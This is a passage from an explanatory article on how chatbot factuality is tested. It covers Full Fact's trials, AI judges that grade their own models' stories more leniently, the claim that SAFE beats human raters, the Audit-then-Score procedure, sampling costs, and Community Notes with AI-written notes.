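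OpenAI objected that staff had used its developer interface, which doesn't give the typical experience of ChatGPT, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves. The second objection is important because about 27 of the 33 earlier entries concern images or videos. A model that couldn't open the posts would have had to either guess or report that it couldn't see them. ChatGPT identified an AI-generated picture of a political rally as a car boot sale.

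Google said Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel. When it retested the claims on the Gemini website, they were "consistently debunked". Google's objection is fair for the two older versions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to what Full Fact described as Google's latest generation. The retest came after Full Fact had published its articles, so it can't show how the website would have answered before then. X didn't respond to questions about Grok.

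The chatbots did much better in NPR's test. NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of the false stories used in that test, whereas Full Fact asked its first questions before its own articles existed. This timing and Full Fact's many questions about pictures probably explain part of the difference.

Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists the five criteria for the daily test that followed this trial: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. In the first results, published in October 2026, no model repeated the central misinformation behind Full Fact's more sensitive civic questions, but some presented old policies or figures as current. Full Fact plans more reports over the next year.

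The design also saves work. Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers per chatbot, but staff need to research only 22 reference answers and update them when the facts change. But Full Fact publishes its questions, so a developer could fix those answers and leave similar ones wrong. Keeping some questions secret until the end of each round would help prevent this.

### Circular evidence

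A correct answer after Full Fact's article appeared shows that the chatbot could find a fact-check, not that it could have checked the claim itself. Models given summaries of PolitiFact's articles also had existing fact-checks to draw on.

Chatbots also depend on fact-checkers for new material but make it harder for fact-checkers to earn money. Angie Holan, who now runs the IFCN, told the 2026 conference that AI-generated summaries had undercut fact-checkers' business models. A reader who gets the verdict from a summary has little reason to visit the fact-checker's page, whose revenue funds further fact-checks.

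Checking also becomes circular when a model's mistake is later used as evidence that the mistake is true. Suppose a chatbot invents a quotation, a website publishes it without checking, and an AI judge finds the page and marks the quotation "supported". Yao and colleagues point to "news farms" that publish AI-written stories for advertising money. In Full Fact's trial, one Gemini model falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

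A judge that used approved sites and traced reports to their origin would keep out much of this material. For older facts, it could also prefer pages published before chatbots became common in late 2022. These steps don't fully solve the problem for breaking news, when even a reliable newsroom may repeat a false report.

A related model may also be a poor judge. Yao and colleagues tested models on stories that all contained something false, and counted how often each model got the verdict on a whole story wrong.

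| Judge | GPT-4o's 47 stories | GLM's 45 stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 wrong | 2 wrong |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 wrong | 2 wrong |
| GLM-4 | 8 wrong | 10 wrong |

Yao and colleagues report that both GPT-4o and GLM, a Chinese model, made more wrong judgements about claims from their own stories. For whole stories, the evidence is much stronger for GLM, which made five times as many mistakes on its own stories as GPT-4o made on the same stories. GPT-4o also did worse on its own stories than on GLM's, but GPT-4o's stories may have been harder to judge. GPT-4 Turbo also did worse on them than on GLM's, and GLM-4 did almost as badly on them as GPT-4o did.

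*NewsBench* may have this problem with neutrality as well as factuality. A Claude model judged neutrality, and Claude came a close second, though that ranking may be fair. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same web text and may have picked up the same myths, so people need to check some of the verdicts even when the judge comes from another company.

### Which humans did SAFE beat?

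Google DeepMind claimed in 2024 that its AI judge, SAFE, was better at fact-checking than human raters. If AI judges were already better than people, human checks would be a waste of money. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE correct in 76. SAFE also cost about a twentieth as much as the human raters.

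If SAFE and the human annotators were both right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the annotators at most 79%. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

The human labels came from *FActScore* (2023), and its raters were somewhat better qualified than Marcus suggested. They were freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise, passed a two-hour test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. But they could use only preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search Google. A rater who correctly marked a claim "not supported" by Wikipedia could be judged wrong, and SAFE right, because another website confirmed the claim. The comparison therefore measured access to evidence as well as judgement.

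In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, people could search the whole internet for evidence on 786 claims from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority of these people on 84% of the claims. That is a good result for a cheap method, although biographies are fairly easy to check and the test treats the majority's judgment as correct.

More recent work with experts has had mixed results. The *NewsBench* judge caught some errors experts had missed but also rejected many true claims. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), Forum AI described its factual grading as "at an earlier stage of validation".

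Huang and colleagues found that experts can also do badly at checking claims. They asked specialists with PhD-level training, who had all published research in their field, to check claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause or a missing qualification.

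Working alone, the specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden tests right. Even if they wrongly rejected every true claim in those tests, they must have missed about a quarter of the planted errors. They were subject specialists, not professional fact-checkers, and nobody has shown whether checkers who know less about the subject would do better or worse.

The same specialists reached 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI systems. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time they spent on the claims. Planted errors may also be easier for the AI systems to catch than natural ones. Still, the gain is large enough to suggest that experts' time is better spent reviewing evidence than searching for it on their own.

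### Auditing an AI judge

Huang and colleagues turned this into a procedure called Audit-then-Score:

1. Experts give each claim a first label and a reason.
2. An AI judge labels the same claims. Wherever it disagrees, it has to supply its own reason and evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two reasons and changes the label if the judge's case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the judge against the revised labels and save the new version of the test.

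This is close to a newsroom's corrections policy, with a record of what changed and why. It also saves experts from rechecking claims that everyone agrees on.

An error that the expert and the judge share never reaches the auditor. The procedure may also favour judges similar to those used to revise the labels. Huang and colleagues' own checking system scored 27.5 points higher than SAFE on the resulting test, but systems like theirs had helped shape it. They also tried replacing the human auditor with an AI, with encouraging results. Using an AI auditor routinely would bring back the problem of models judging each other, so people would still need to check some of its decisions.

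### Checking a random sample in depth

A random sample can catch errors that everyone has missed. Checking every claim in 300 of the 12,500 answers would cost about $34,000. If 36% of the sampled answers contained an error, the true share would probably be within 5 or 6 percentage points of that. This margin depends almost entirely on the sample size, so it would be nearly the same for 300 answers drawn from 12 million.

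Comparing four models by checking 300 answers from each would cost $135,000, and a difference of less than about 8 percentage points between two of them could easily be due to chance.

An AI judge can make the sample go further. Suppose it labels all 187,500 claims and flags 9,000 as false. People then check random samples from both groups:

| Judge's verdict | Claims | People check | Errors they find | Estimated errors overall |
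|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 9,000 | 500 | 300 (60%) | 5,400 |
| True | 178,500 | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 1,785 |

The estimated error rate is 3.8% (7,185 out of 187,500), compared with the judge's figure of 4.8%. Checking the 1,500 claims costs $11,250.

Checking only the flagged claims would miss about a quarter of the errors in this example. The estimate for accepted claims is also the least certain, because ten errors in a sample of 1,000 could easily mean a true total from 900 to 3,200. A developer with more money should probably spend it on checking more accepted claims.

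A random sample of 300 answers would most likely miss a fatal drug dose that appeared in one answer in 2,000. Adding important and risky claims to the sample makes such errors easier to find. Huang and colleagues favoured claims of this kind when choosing claims for their experts.

### Notes that both sides accept

Some platforms ask ordinary users to check posts. *A Modest Ox Examining Two Approaches to Testing Crowdsourced Fact Checking* (2021), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, gives the usual argument for this. Facebook had about 2 billion daily users at the time, but there were only a few hundred fact-checking organisations worldwide.

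X's Community Notes asks for more than a majority. Users write notes that add context to a post, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X's software then estimates how much of a note's support comes from people who already share its viewpoint:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

X's software infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, without asking which party they support. If 50 people in one camp like a note and 50 in the other dislike it, viewpoint explains most of the votes and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If 35 people in each camp like it, viewpoint explains very little and the score rises. X shows the note publicly only if the score is high enough. Meta chose a similar system to replace fact-checkers in the United States.

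In July 2025, X began a pilot that lets AI programs write notes too. People still rate them, and an AI-written note needs the same support from both camps before it appears. This helps with volume, because writing a note takes longer than rating one. But a program trained on those ratings would learn to write notes that people find helpful, and people might rate a confident note highly even if it contains a false detail. Professional fact-checkers could check a random sample of the published notes to see how often this happens.

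The method doesn't transfer easily to chatbots, because it needs many people to rate the same text. A developer would first have to publish a sample of answers, with private details removed, and recruit raters with different political views. Their agreement would be more useful for judging whether an answer is one-sided or leaves a false impression than for deciding whether a claim is true. Both camps can believe the same myth, and if one camp strongly believes a falsehood, a note correcting it may never get enough support to appear.
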